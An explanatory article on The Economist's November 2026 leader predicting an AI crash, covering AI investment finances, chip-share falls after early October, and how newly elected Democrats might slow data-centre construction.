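# The Economist's November 2026 cover story predicting an AI crash

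## What state was the AI boom in before the cover appeared?

In mid-November 2026 *The Economist*, a British weekly magazine, ran a cover story predicting an AI crash. It cited a scandal at Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, and plans by Democrats, who had won control of Congress on 3 November, to restrict data centres. Some investors took the cover as a sign to buy AI shares, because they believe magazine covers tend to be wrong about markets.

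An AI crash could mean a large, fast fall in share prices, in investment in data centres and chips, or in the financial health of the companies involved. One can fall without the others. By 2 November, the day before the election, chipmakers' shares had lost about a fifth of their value in four weeks, but investment showed no sign of falling.

AI-linked companies gained around $27 trillion in stock-market value in the four years after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT, according to The Week's *The AI bubble* (2026), and they now make up about 30% of all US shares by value. The Week also cites a projection from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, that spending on data centres, power, chips and computer equipment will reach $10 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.6% of US national income every year, a larger share than was spent on electrification, the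 highways or the internet.

### Who pays whom

Most of that money buys compute, the computing power needed to build and run AI models. The payments pass through a chain of companies, starting when people and businesses pay AI labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the models and sell access to them.

An AI lab pays for chips and electricity each time a user makes a request, so its costs grow with its audience, whereas a software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost. Dayen (2026), in *The Week AI Blinked?*, gave the example of Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that went bankrupt in October 2026. It had 12 million active users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or roughly 70 cents per user. Dayen thinks the whole industry has this problem. One small company that was also fighting several lawsuits is weak evidence for that, but any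 lab whose prices don't cover the cost of serving its users will lose more money as its audience grows.

Labs rent most of their compute from cloud companies and commit to paying for it well in advance. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to its S-1, the document a company files with the US regulator before it first sells shares to the public (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also plans to set up its own data centres. Its income is much less certain than its bills. Customers can leave at any time, and if demand slows, Anthropic still owes the cloud companies what it promised them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

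The largest of those cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller ones that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Both kinds do the building, and the money they spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips is called capital spending. A Bank of America analyst quoted in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (Ehsan, 2026) said analysts' forecasts for hyperscalers' capital spending have tripled, from $330 billion in early 2025 to $1 trillion. Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta account for most of the expansion, and Oracle's part in it is growing.

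Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. If a cloud company's operations bring in 100 and it spends 130 on data centres, its free cash flow is minus 30, and it has to cover the gap by borrowing, selling new shares or drawing on its savings. It can still report a healthy profit, because accountants spread the 130 over the years the company expects to use the data centres. This yearly charge, called depreciation, is 26 if the company expects to use them for five years. The company spends the cash up front, but most of the cost reduces profit in later years, whether or not anyone is renting the data centres by then.

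The cloud companies pay Nvidia and its rivals, such as AMD and Broadcom, which in turn pay the manufacturers and memory makers. The last companies in the chain sell machinery to chip factories. Ehsan considers them the most exposed, because a chipmaker can quickly put off building a factory when its own customers order less.

Lenders supply money at every stage. A hyperscaler can pay for much of its construction with income from older businesses, such as advertising or online shopping, but a neocloud has no such income. In mid-October, bondholders were selling CoreWeave's debt after its shares had fallen 15%, according to a headline accompanying 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). A bond is a loan that investors can sell to each other. When many of them sell, its price drops and buyers get a higher return, so the company has to offer a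 higher interest rate the next time it borrows. One extra percentage point on $10 billion of debt adds $100 million a year in interest.

Investors borrow too, so they can buy more shares than their own money would allow. The International Monetary Fund warned in October that AI-related assets could fall if investment or profits disappointed, and that borrowing and concentrated holdings could make the fall worse, as EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) reported.

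### Circular financing

Some of a chipmaker's revenue may come from circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products.

Say a chipmaker invests money in a lab in return for shares, and the lab then spends that money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's revenue rises by the amount it invested, although no outside customer has paid anything.

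The rest of the chipmaker's accounts also look good. If the chips cost 4 to make, it reports a profit of 6 on the sale. Its free cash flow also rises by 6, because that measure includes the 10 from the sale and the 4 spent making the chips but excludes the purchase of shares in another company, which is not capital spending. Yet the chipmaker ends up with 4 less in the bank and a stake in the lab, because it paid the lab 10 for the shares, spent 4 making the chips and got 10 back.

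Whether this was a good deal depends on how many of the lab's users pay. If enough do, the stake holds its value and the lab buys its next chips with their money. If too few do, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer. The arrangement isn't improper in itself (carmakers have long lent money to people who buy their cars), but it makes the chipmaker's revenue a poorer guide to demand. A guarantee has a similar effect, though the chipmaker puts up no cash at the start. It promises a lender that it will repay the customer's loan if the customer can't, and the customer uses the loan to buy chips.

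Nvidia did business of this kind and owned a stake in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) quotes Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, on Nvidia's "vendor financing and financing guarantees". Speaking on 13 November, the day after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, Hayes said the end of that support would be a heavy short-term blow to the industry. His remark shows that at least one professional investor believed other AI companies depended on Nvidia's money, but not how much of Nvidia's revenue came from customers it had funded.

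### Share prices up to 2 November

US stocks reached their autumn high on 6 October, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite both closed at records and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said that demand for computing still exceeded supply. There was some unease even then. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the Swiss bank UBS remained confident about AI but noted that fewer companies were now responsible for the market's gains. The US government was paying about 5.3% a year to borrow for ten years, a rate that influences what other borrowers pay.

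Chip shares then fell for eight trading days in a row. EconoTimes reports that the Philadelphia semiconductor index (SOX), the usual measure of chip shares, closed at 13,217.82 on 6 October and 11,137.29 on 16 October, a loss of 15.7%. It was the index's longest losing run since October 2008. Ehsan saw little resemblance to that year, when the cause was a credit crisis. The VIX, which measures how much traders expect share prices to move, stood at about 16 on 15 October, below the 20 that people usually take as a sign of high fear. Nvidia also held up far better than its rivals, losing 1.4% on the last day of the run while AMD lost 6%.

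A small recovery on 19 October didn't last. On 22 October the chip index fell 6.7% as investors questioned the payoff from AI spending, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which holds more companies from older industries, rose slightly that day. In the last week of October Alphabet lost nearly half a trillion dollars of market value after disappointing results. That Friday, Intel's shares were down 28% at one point, and the chip index more than 7%, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026).

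Monday 2 November was the last trading day before the election. The chip index fell another 3.37%, Intel nearly 9% and AMD more than 7%, according to a morning bulletin from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *纳指跌超1%，费城半导体指数跌超3%；国际油价大幅收跌* (2026). The other indices' closing levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech sell-off offsets industrial gains* (2026). The chip index level below is calculated from the next day's trading, when the index was up 2.3% at 10,576.16, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨2.3%，报10576.16点* (2026).

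| Index | Close on 6 October | Close on 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | 13,217.82 | about 10,338 | −22% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,599.79 | 25,164.32 | −8.8% |
| S&P 500 | 7,818.93 | 7,541.40 | −3.5% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 51,521.28 | 51,983.98 | +0.9% |

Chip shares had fallen, and technology shares in general had fallen less. The broad American stock market was down only a little, and the Dow was up slightly.

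Investors describe such falls by their drawdown, the percentage by which a price has dropped from its latest peak. A drawdown of 22% takes a rise of about 28% to undo, because the rise starts from a lower level. The size of a drawdown also depends on which peak is used. Mawson (2026) reported in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* that State Street Investment Management, a large American fund manager, put global chip shares in a 20% drawdown before the election, close to the fall in the table. But chip shares had been higher before the autumn. On Ehsan's figures, a fund that tracks a similar group of companies was already about 10% below its high for the past year on 6 October. If that fund moved in line with the chip index until 2 November, it was then about 30% below that high.

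Other comparisons make the fall look less serious. State Street noted that chip shares had fallen considerably further in 2022 and 2025. The chip index ended 2025 at 7,083.13, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), so on 2 November it was still up about 46% on the year.

### What analysts blamed

Analysts named four main pressures.

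- Borrowing costs had risen, and as Brian Levitt of the fund manager Invesco put it in Mawson's article, a new project has to earn more to be worth building when the loan behind it costs more.
- Depreciation was growing, because each year's new data centres add a charge against the profits of the years that follow.
- Free cash flow had turned negative at some companies, which left them needing to borrow in order to keep building.
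- Returns were uncertain, and the industry analyst Robert Castellano asked whether Wall Street had mistaken announcements of spending for computing capacity that someone would finance, use and make a profit on.

Mawson's article appeared on 9 November, after the election, and people find it easy to explain a fall once it has happened. In this case much of the diagnosis is on record from before the vote. On 17 October Ehsan blamed oil prices, interest rates and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Oil had passed $100 a barrel, which pushes up inflation and makes further rises in interest rates more likely. Two days later The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) reported the worry that higher rates could curb investment in AI infrastructure. And on 30 October Rapley (2026), in *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic*, wrote that investors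 had begun to reward companies whose spending was bringing in cash and to punish those whose spending was not. (Rapley also dated the Nasdaq's peak to the spring, which can't be right given the records in October.)

None of this had yet affected orders. Worldwide chip sales came to $172.58 billion in September, 146.8% more than a year earlier, according to industry figures in EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, had just reported revenue growth of 41%. In October Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion. But September's sales reflected buyers' past decisions more than their future orders, which were what worried shareholders.

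## What did The Economist say would happen?

*The Economist* published its cover story in the week after the election. By then Nvidia, which had held up better than its rivals in October, was falling too. The words on the cover were "Whatever next?", according to Kuemmerle's *Does the Economist cover indicator still work?* (2026), an issue of his newsletter on commodity markets. The forecast was in the headline of the leader inside, an unsigned editorial giving the magazine's opinion, rather than on the cover. That headline was probably "Why you should expect AI to crash".

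The cover story most likely ran in the issue dated Saturday 14 November. Kuemmerle, writing on Monday the 16th, called it that week's cover, and he dated an earlier cover, "Will bonds blow up?", to 10 October, also a Saturday. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, so the magazine went to press at about the time he left.

Descriptions of the story are second-hand and short. Kuemmerle calls it "a cover about AI money drying up". *《經濟學人》淪最強反指標？* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster's news site 三立新聞網, reports that the magazine foretold an imminent AI crash and hinted at trouble at Nvidia. Neither mentions the Democrats' plans to restrict data centres, the other reason the magazine cited. Neither gives a deadline, a probability, the size of the fall or any advice to readers. "Imminent" may be the broadcaster's word and not the magazine's. These descriptions are too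 short to reconstruct the leader's argument, but they help to narrow down what kind of crash the magazine meant.

The themes were common that month. In *What AI's nightmare November means for politics, power and business*, a podcast from the London think tank Chatham House, Maddox (2026) also grouped voter discontent, scandal and market setbacks as the industry's troubles.

### Which crash?

"Expect AI to crash" could be a prediction about share prices, about investment or about the technology itself.

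Kuemmerle's phrase fits investment best. If lenders and shareholders stop covering a cloud company's negative free cash flow, it has to build less and order fewer chips. Share prices would probably fall too, and might fall first. If a neocloud needs to raise $10 billion by selling new shares and its share price halves, it has to sell twice as many. That leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company and makes new shareholders harder to find.

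The crash in the Taiwanese report seems to be more about share prices. The report's word for crash, 崩盤, usually means a market collapse, and the investors it describes were deciding whether to buy AI shares.

Neither account suggests that the magazine expected the technology to fail. Two months earlier, on 16 September 2026, its daily podcast ran an episode called *The end of the world is AI?* about whether AI was becoming uncontrollably powerful and whether a pause in its development was possible. The episode doesn't establish the magazine's own position, but the magazine would have had little reason to raise these questions if it thought AI was about to stop working.

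Someone can also expect a financial crash and still think highly of the technology. On 12 November, Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, asked two other economists about a bubble. One of them, Jared Bernstein, called AI "probably a bubble" and in the same answer said it was likely to raise productivity significantly and might even be transformational. Krugman described himself as surprisingly uncertain. At least one critic of the magazine also focused on money rather than on what AI can do. The German news item *Hat die Economist-Analyse den wahren Wert von KI-Aktien dramatisch unterschätzt?* (2026) summarises an analysis on the investment site Seeking Alpha, which mainly claimed that *The Economist* may have fundamentally underestimated AI's potential returns. That analysis may have been about a different article, so it is only weak evidence about the leader.

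### What would prove the magazine wrong?

A forecast with no deadline can't be proved wrong, because the crash could still come later. For comparison, Dario Perkins, a strategist at the research firm TS Lombard, published a forecast with a date on 22 October. According to 董, in *AI崩盘终极推演*, Perkins expects the boom in AI capital spending to end in early 2028. The S&P 500 would then fall 30% and technology shares 40%, wiping out about $20 trillion of market value. The drop in spending would take about 2 percentage points off US national income and eliminate about 800,000 jobs connected with building data centres. Lenders would lose $125 billion to $190 billion. He doesn't expect a repeat of 2008, because households and companies are financially healthy and the US central bank has plenty of room to cut interest rates.

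Perkins's numbers may all be wrong, but they can be checked by the end of 2028. The magazine's headline can be made checkable too, by choosing a deadline and a size of fall for each of its possible meanings.

| What crashes | The prediction is wrong if | Answer due | Support in accounts of the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | the Nasdaq Composite does not close 30% below its level of 13 November 2026 within a year | November 2027 | 三立新聞網's word for crash |
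| Investment | hyperscalers' capital spending does not fall by at least 20% in 2027 | early 2028, when companies report their results | Kuemmerle's "money drying up" |
| The technology | a larger share of American businesses use AI at the end of 2027 than in November 2026 | early 2028 | none |

These thresholds are a matter of judgement. The first starts from 13 November, the last trading day before the issue's date, so that the magazine gets no credit for earlier falls. It uses the Nasdaq because chip shares swing too widely to be a good test.

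The second test leaves out the possibility that the magazine could be right about share prices but wrong about investment. Perkins thinks slower growth in spending would be enough to burst the bubble, even if spending never fell. Suppose cloud companies spend 600 one year, 1,000 the next and 1,000 again the year after. Their suppliers' sales rise by two-thirds, then stay at that record level. If investors had expected another big increase, a chipmaker's share price would drop.

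A more direct test of "money drying up" is whether AI companies can still borrow. Perkins expects them to issue about $700 billion of new bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from hyperscalers. If they sell that much at interest rates they can afford, the money hasn't dried up. Borrowing would probably become expensive before it became impossible, and it was already expensive for the weakest borrowers, with some neoclouds paying as much as 15% a year.

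Business use is a better measure of the technology than the number of people who have tried a chatbot. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. In late 2025, *The Economist* used that survey in *Investors bet on AI boom* to argue that companies were pulling back from AI while investment soared. This measure is imperfect, because AI could keep improving while firms found it too expensive or awkward to use.

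When the cover appeared, a fall in investment was still a forecast. 方 (2026) reported in *美股修正恐慌蔓延 反向指標揭示非理性拋售契機* on 19 November that Perkins had observed that the big cloud companies had not cut their capital spending. Perkins saw this as an essential difference from 2000, when demand from the internet's end customers suddenly collapsed.

If Perkins is right about early 2028, the magazine will have been right that a crash was coming, but a reader who sold because of the headline in November 2026 could have missed more than a year of rising prices.

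### What had the magazine said before?

*The Economist* had worried about an AI bubble for about two years. In *Big tech invests $400 billion*, apparently published in 2024, it described the mania in San Francisco and asked whether slow adoption and narrow use of AI could burst the bubble.

*The Economist* returned to the subject in September 2025 with *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*. America's large technology companies were about to spend nearly $400 billion in a year on AI infrastructure, and analysts expected worldwide spending on data centres to pass $3 trillion by the end of 2028. Given the size of these bets, the magazine asked what would happen when investors wanted their money back. It expected the pain to be "swift and severe" if the technology failed, but did not predict that it would fail.

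In its coverage at that time, *The Economist* worried mainly about the gap between spending and income. *What if the AI bubble bursts* put the AI revenue of the West's leading AI companies at $50 billion a year, less than 2% of the $2.9 trillion that the bank Morgan Stanley expected the world to invest in new data centres between 2025 and 2028. That comparison makes the gap look wider than it was, because it sets one year's revenue against four years' investment. Spread evenly, the investment comes to $725 billion a year. Revenue was about 7% of that and, as the magazine acknowledged, growing fast. The magazine was also concerned about depreciation, because a company that overestimates how long its hardware will last reports too much profit.

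In November 2025 the magazine's annual issue of predictions, *The World Ahead 2026*, asked "Will the bubble burst?", in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog. The passage called revenue of $50 billion "measly", about an eighth of what Apple or Alphabet takes in, and began its answer by comparing AI with the railways. Many investors in Britain's railways lost heavily when share prices collapsed in the 1840s, but the country kept the railways and went on building more.

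*The Economist*'s *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, probably from around the same time, described how a crash in American share prices could cause a recession elsewhere. Americans who lost money on shares would spend less. Enough Americans own shares for this to matter. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), 62% reported owning stocks. Lower spending would mean fewer imports, and Chinese manufacturers, who were already exporting less to America, would send more of their goods to Europe and the rest of Asia. Governments there would come under pressure to put up trade barriers. Countries such as France and Britain could do little to support their economies, because markets would not let them borrow much more. The magazine concluded that many people were predicting an American crash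 but the world wasn't prepared for one.

The early September 2026 cover, which showed Huang as "The sorcerer of silicon", at first seems an exception to this gloom. Kuemmerle, who sorts covers by the tone of their headline and image, counts it as optimistic about AI shares and the November cover as pessimistic, so on his reading the magazine reversed itself in about ten weeks. Nvidia's shares fell 29% between the two covers.

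The portrait is weak evidence for that reading. A magazine can put a powerful businessman on its cover without recommending his company's shares, and "sorcerer" is an ambiguous compliment. The leaders and articles of the previous two years are better evidence of the magazine's views, and in them it consistently doubted whether the spending would pay off. In 2025 it asked what would happen if the boom went wrong. In November 2026, if the reported headline is correct, it sounded more certain and told readers to expect a crash.

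The figures The Economist had worried about in 2025 only partly explain the change. According to 董, TS Lombard thinks AI revenue must reach $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030, about 14 times its current level. That implies current revenue of roughly $200 billion, against capital spending of about $1 trillion a year. A year earlier, the magazine's own figures were $50 billion of revenue and $400 billion of spending. The two sets may not cover the same companies, but revenue appears to have grown from about an eighth of spending to about a fifth. In dollars, the gap more than doubled, from $350 billion to $800 billion. Lenders, shareholders and the companies' older businesses have to cover that gap, so it could grow large enough to frighten investors even while AI revenue was rising faster than spending.

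Growing alarm in *The Economist* has not been a reliable sign of a crash. Researchers at Cambridge and London Business School used AI to analyse nearly 800,000 of its articles published over 170 years, tracking the language of speculation, valuation and risk. As 方 describes the results, the latest reading was a 97% probability of a bubble, about as high as just before the financial crisis of 2007. Yet a crash had followed only 6% of similarly high readings. Whether 6% is low depends on how often crashes came without such a warning. If that was 2%, a crash would be three times as likely after a high reading, but most high readings would still not be followed by one. The study also measured language across the whole magazine, where a nervous tone is much more common than a leader telling readers to expect a crash.

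## Can the Democrats who won the midterms slow data centres?

The Democrats can slow data centres, mainly those due from 2028 onwards, and they will act mostly through state governments. *The Economist* cited their plans as a reason to expect a crash, but builders have already started on most of the capacity due in 2027, and few of the winners promised to stop construction for good.

### What voters decided on 3 November

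*Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Gina Hinojosa, Amy Acton and Keisha Lance Bottoms had campaigned on restricting data centres. Texas has more data centre capacity running or under construction than any other state.

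Ohio held 21 local votes on data centres in 18 communities, and the side that wanted restrictions won them all (The VW Independent, *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot*, 2026). Voters in Piqua banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving one for Meta. National counts differ slightly. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 40 wins for restrictions in 41 contests, while *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) lists 46 in 47. The exception in both is Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where the ballot wording didn't mention data centres.

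Mawson reported that 56% of voters in an exit poll for NBC called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Other polls seem to contradict this. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that only 3% of voters in an October NBC poll named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that after the election the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

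Voters could call several issues a major factor in the exit poll, but in the other poll they could name only one as the most important. Someone who voted over the cost of living, and who blames data centres for higher electricity bills, would be in the 56% but not in the 3%. Lundry, who ran a tracker of the local votes, thinks the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see.

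If he is right, a governor may be able to satisfy many voters by making data centres pay more, without stopping them. But most voters, including most Republicans, don't want a data centre nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

### What the winners promised

Hinojosa promised to pause new projects in Texas until residents had stronger protections, to require union labour and to end tax subsidies, according to KFYI's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026). KFYI reported that the pause would last until the state legislature meets in January. She takes office only on 19 January, so the pause would end almost as soon as it began, and that can't be the whole plan. Parekh's *AI: The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers, a Glass Half Full* (2026) describes the pause as a block on new approvals until the legislature passes safeguards, which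 could take much longer.

Acton wants a moratorium in Ohio that would exempt developers who cover all their utility costs, use union labour and meet environmental standards. Bottoms promised a pause across Georgia while the state studies how data centres affect electricity bills, communities and the environment.

These three took some of the tougher positions. Data Center Watch examined the positions of 34 winning governors in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Twelve backed a ban or moratorium, and 20 backed regulation or conditions. One of the 12 was a Republican, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire. The consultancy Rystad Energy found in *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) that most of the winners had campaigned on making data centres pay for their grid costs rather than on stopping them.

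Some commentators expected worse. In *On the Money*, Baker (2026), an economist who would welcome the end of what he calls the AI bubble, thought the prospects for mass building of data centres looked much bleaker for the rest of the decade and beyond. Parekh, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that on the morning after the vote OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to reset their data centre capacity for 2027. He also mentions an unnamed prominent AI investor who thought 25% to 35% of next year's American data centre construction could be at risk.

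That last estimate looks too high. The 20 leading states expect 33.8 gigawatts (GW) of new data centre capacity in 2027, measured by electrical power. Roughly three-quarters of it was already under construction before the election, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Even the investor's lower figure would therefore require states to block nearly every project that hadn't started construction by then.

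### What each level of government can stop

Local governments can act fastest, because they control local land use. Upper Sandusky, an Ohio city of fewer than 7,000 people, voted on Tuesday 3 November to ban data centres. By Thursday the company that wanted to build a gas plant there to power a neighbouring data centre had more or less conceded that the project was over.

But the ban ends at the city limits, and a developer can try the next town. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums before the election (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), and it was still one of the five largest markets for planned data centres. Some of the votes also had little direct effect. Nine of the 40 victories in Bonatesta's count were advisory. In Wilmington, where about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres for data centres, the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed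 months earlier.

A statewide rule would be harder to avoid. Campaigners in Ohio want a vote in 2027 on amending the state constitution to prohibit any data centre that draws more than 25 megawatts. The amendment would rule out most of the large sites that AI companies want. The campaigners still have to get it onto the ballot and win the vote.

Governors have more reach than towns and can move almost as quickly. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican whom Hinojosa defeated, halted approvals of new grid connections in Texas while regulators audited proposed projects, and he later told regulators to pause new permits too. Hinojosa could give similar orders soon after 19 January. Such a pause mostly affects projects still waiting for approval, and a governor can end it as easily as order it. Abbott lifted his on 17 November, according to Rystad Energy.

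Tax breaks are slower to remove, because many are written into state laws that only the legislature can repeal. Democrats won the Texas House, but Republicans kept the Senate there and in Georgia, and both chambers in Ohio, so the new governors of all three states will need Republican votes to change the law. In Wisconsin, though, Democrats now control the whole state government, and David Crowley, the incoming Democratic governor, wants to abolish the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. Losing an exemption raises a company's costs but doesn't prohibit it from building. At a tax rate of 6%, a company that buys $10 billion of chips pays another $600 million.

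Utility regulators decide who pays for new power lines and what a customer must promise before it gets a grid connection. They usually take months to change these rules, and a new governor can't always replace the regulators. In Georgia, for example, voters elect them directly. But the rules can last for years, and Rystad Energy thinks they could do more lasting damage to speculative projects than a pause would.

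Suppose a developer needs one site but requests power at five to see which is ready first. If requests cost little, all five appear in the forecasts. If each requires a large deposit and a promise to pay for the electricity for ten years, the developer will probably drop four. Planned capacity then falls by 80%, but the developer still builds the one site it needed.

Congress could restrict data centres in every state at once, but it is the least likely body to do so soon. The new Congress meets in January and would have to pass a law, which President Trump, perhaps the industry's biggest champion, could veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Data Center Watch could classify only 61 of 393 winning candidates for Congress, or 16%, as supporters of a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Among Republicans the share was 3%.

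A law protecting households from higher electricity bills has better prospects. Data centres were the one area of AI policy in which party predicted a lawmaker's position, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). But protecting households has support in both parties, and many winners from both want some regulation.

Trump can veto federal bills but not a governor's pause, a utility regulator's charges or a town's zoning. His term runs until January 2029. By then, developers will have finished most of what they plan to open in 2028 or will have missed the date for other reasons.

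### How much capacity is exposed?

The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Mawson, citing Reuters. The investment bank Evercore calculated that Texas, Ohio and Georgia account for more than 40% of all planned US capacity, according to Parekh, citing the Wall Street Journal. In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) reached a similar number using a different database, but wrote that the results didn't signal the end of the boom.

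These figures are easy to confuse with each other, and with forecasts of how much will never open.

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| UBS: about 30% | the part of new US capacity due in 2028 that pauses could put at risk |
| Evercore: more than 40% | the part of all planned US capacity that is in Texas, Ohio and Georgia |
| Thomas: 41% | the part of planned US capacity that newly elected governors could pause |
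| Rystad Energy: 77% | the part of capacity announced for 2027–2030 in states that will have Democratic governors |
| Rystad Energy: 16% | the part of the capacity it expects to open that still needs approval |
| Rystad Energy: about 3 GW | the capacity that a Texas pause until September 2027 would delay |

Evercore's figure is based on where projects are, so it includes some that already have permits and others that would never have been built under any governor. Companies have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, but Rystad Energy expects only 121 GW to open in that time. If 16% of that 121 GW still needs approval, politicians could delay about 19 GW. The Texas pause would delay 3 GW, or 2.5% of the 121 GW.

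A pause also postpones capacity rather than eliminating it. If an eight-month pause pushes a data centre's opening from June 2028 to February 2029, its capacity is added in 2029 instead of 2028. The delay still hurts the owner, which may be paying interest on a building that earns nothing, but it still buys the chips eventually.

UBS's 30% is the more worrying figure because it concerns 2028, when Barkin and colleagues expected 62.2 GW of new US capacity, most of it not yet under construction. They considered a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to that capacity. On their forecast, 30% would be almost 19 GW in one year. They expect companies to build much more than Rystad Energy does, so more capacity is at risk in their forecast. In August, though, UBS thought American construction was unlikely to stop, but that worries about electricity prices, water and land would force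 the industry to change how it builds, according to TMTPost's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆* (2026).

The length of the pauses matters more than the number of states that impose them. A pause of a few months in Texas would be a nuisance, but two-year pauses in Texas, Ohio and Georgia together would probably seriously damage the plans for 2028 and 2029.

### Share prices in election week

On Wednesday 4 November, the day after the vote, investors sold shares in the companies that supply data centres and bought shares in some of the companies that pay for them. Microsoft and Amazon rose, and the Dow had its biggest gain in almost 19 months.

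In Thursday's panic, the chip index fell 12.3%, AMD 17% and Dell 15%, according to Parekh. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 6.4%, its worst day since March 2020. The Nasdaq Composite lost an estimated $2.5 trillion of market value, more than on any previous day. Chip shares recovered a little on Friday. Over the week, the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.99% and the chip index 12.75%, according to Mawson's figures.

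Baker's figures for individual companies show how uneven the damage was.

| Type of company | Change over the week |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Micron −22%, Intel −14.4%, Nvidia −8.8% |
| Neoclouds | Nebius −16%, CoreWeave −15.4%, Iren −9.7% |
| Hyperscalers | Oracle −11.2%, Meta −0.8%, Microsoft +1.7%, Alphabet +2.1%, Amazon +7.9% |

Baker attributes the pattern to the hyperscalers' older businesses, which neoclouds lack. A hyperscaler might even gain if local opposition gave it an excuse to build and borrow less. Oracle is the exception, because it has a lot of debt and no such older business to rely on. It also had separate bad news, since Microsoft was cancelling an agreement to rent computing power from it.

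The election doesn't account for all of these losses, because the weekly figures include Monday 2 November, the day before the vote, when chip shares were already falling.

Thursday's fall is also a poor measure of what investors thought the Democrats would do. They had known the main results since Wednesday morning, and some of Thursday's selling was automatic. Parekh mentions a fund that aims to triple the daily movement of chip shares and lost 39% that day. Such a fund holds $300 of shares, or contracts that behave like them, for every $100 its investors have put in. If chip shares fall 12%, it loses $36, which leaves investors with $64 and the fund with $264 of shares. To get back to three times its investors' money, or $192, it has to sell $72 of shares into a market that is already falling.

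State Street dated the fall in chip shares to before the election but thought the result had accelerated it by adding political uncertainty. It also thought investors had overestimated how much the vote would change AI's long-term prospects. Parekh noted that the S&P 500 was only 6% below its high and still up more than 7% for the year.

### Can the building move elsewhere?

Brian Levitt of Invesco accepted that the Democrats could slow construction, but he expected demand for computing to keep growing. He thought a slower pace might even make the expansion healthier. Invesco and State Street both sell funds that hold technology shares, so they have an interest in reassuring people. Still, the elections on 3 November gave businesses no reason to use less AI.

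Slower construction can delay a chipmaker's sales even if demand is unchanged, because a cloud company won't want to pay for chips it has nowhere to plug in.

Companies can try to avoid the restrictions by supplying their own power or moving to another state. SpaceX has arranged for up to 1 GW of floating power at the Port of Brownsville in Texas, according to Parekh. A company with its own supply depends less on a grid connection, but it may still need an air permit, and Abbott had paused those as well. Most of the winning governors didn't call for a pause, but nearly all of them want stricter rules, so a developer that leaves Texas will probably pay more wherever it goes. It will also have to find land and electricity again, and a project that starts over in 2027 may not open in 2028.

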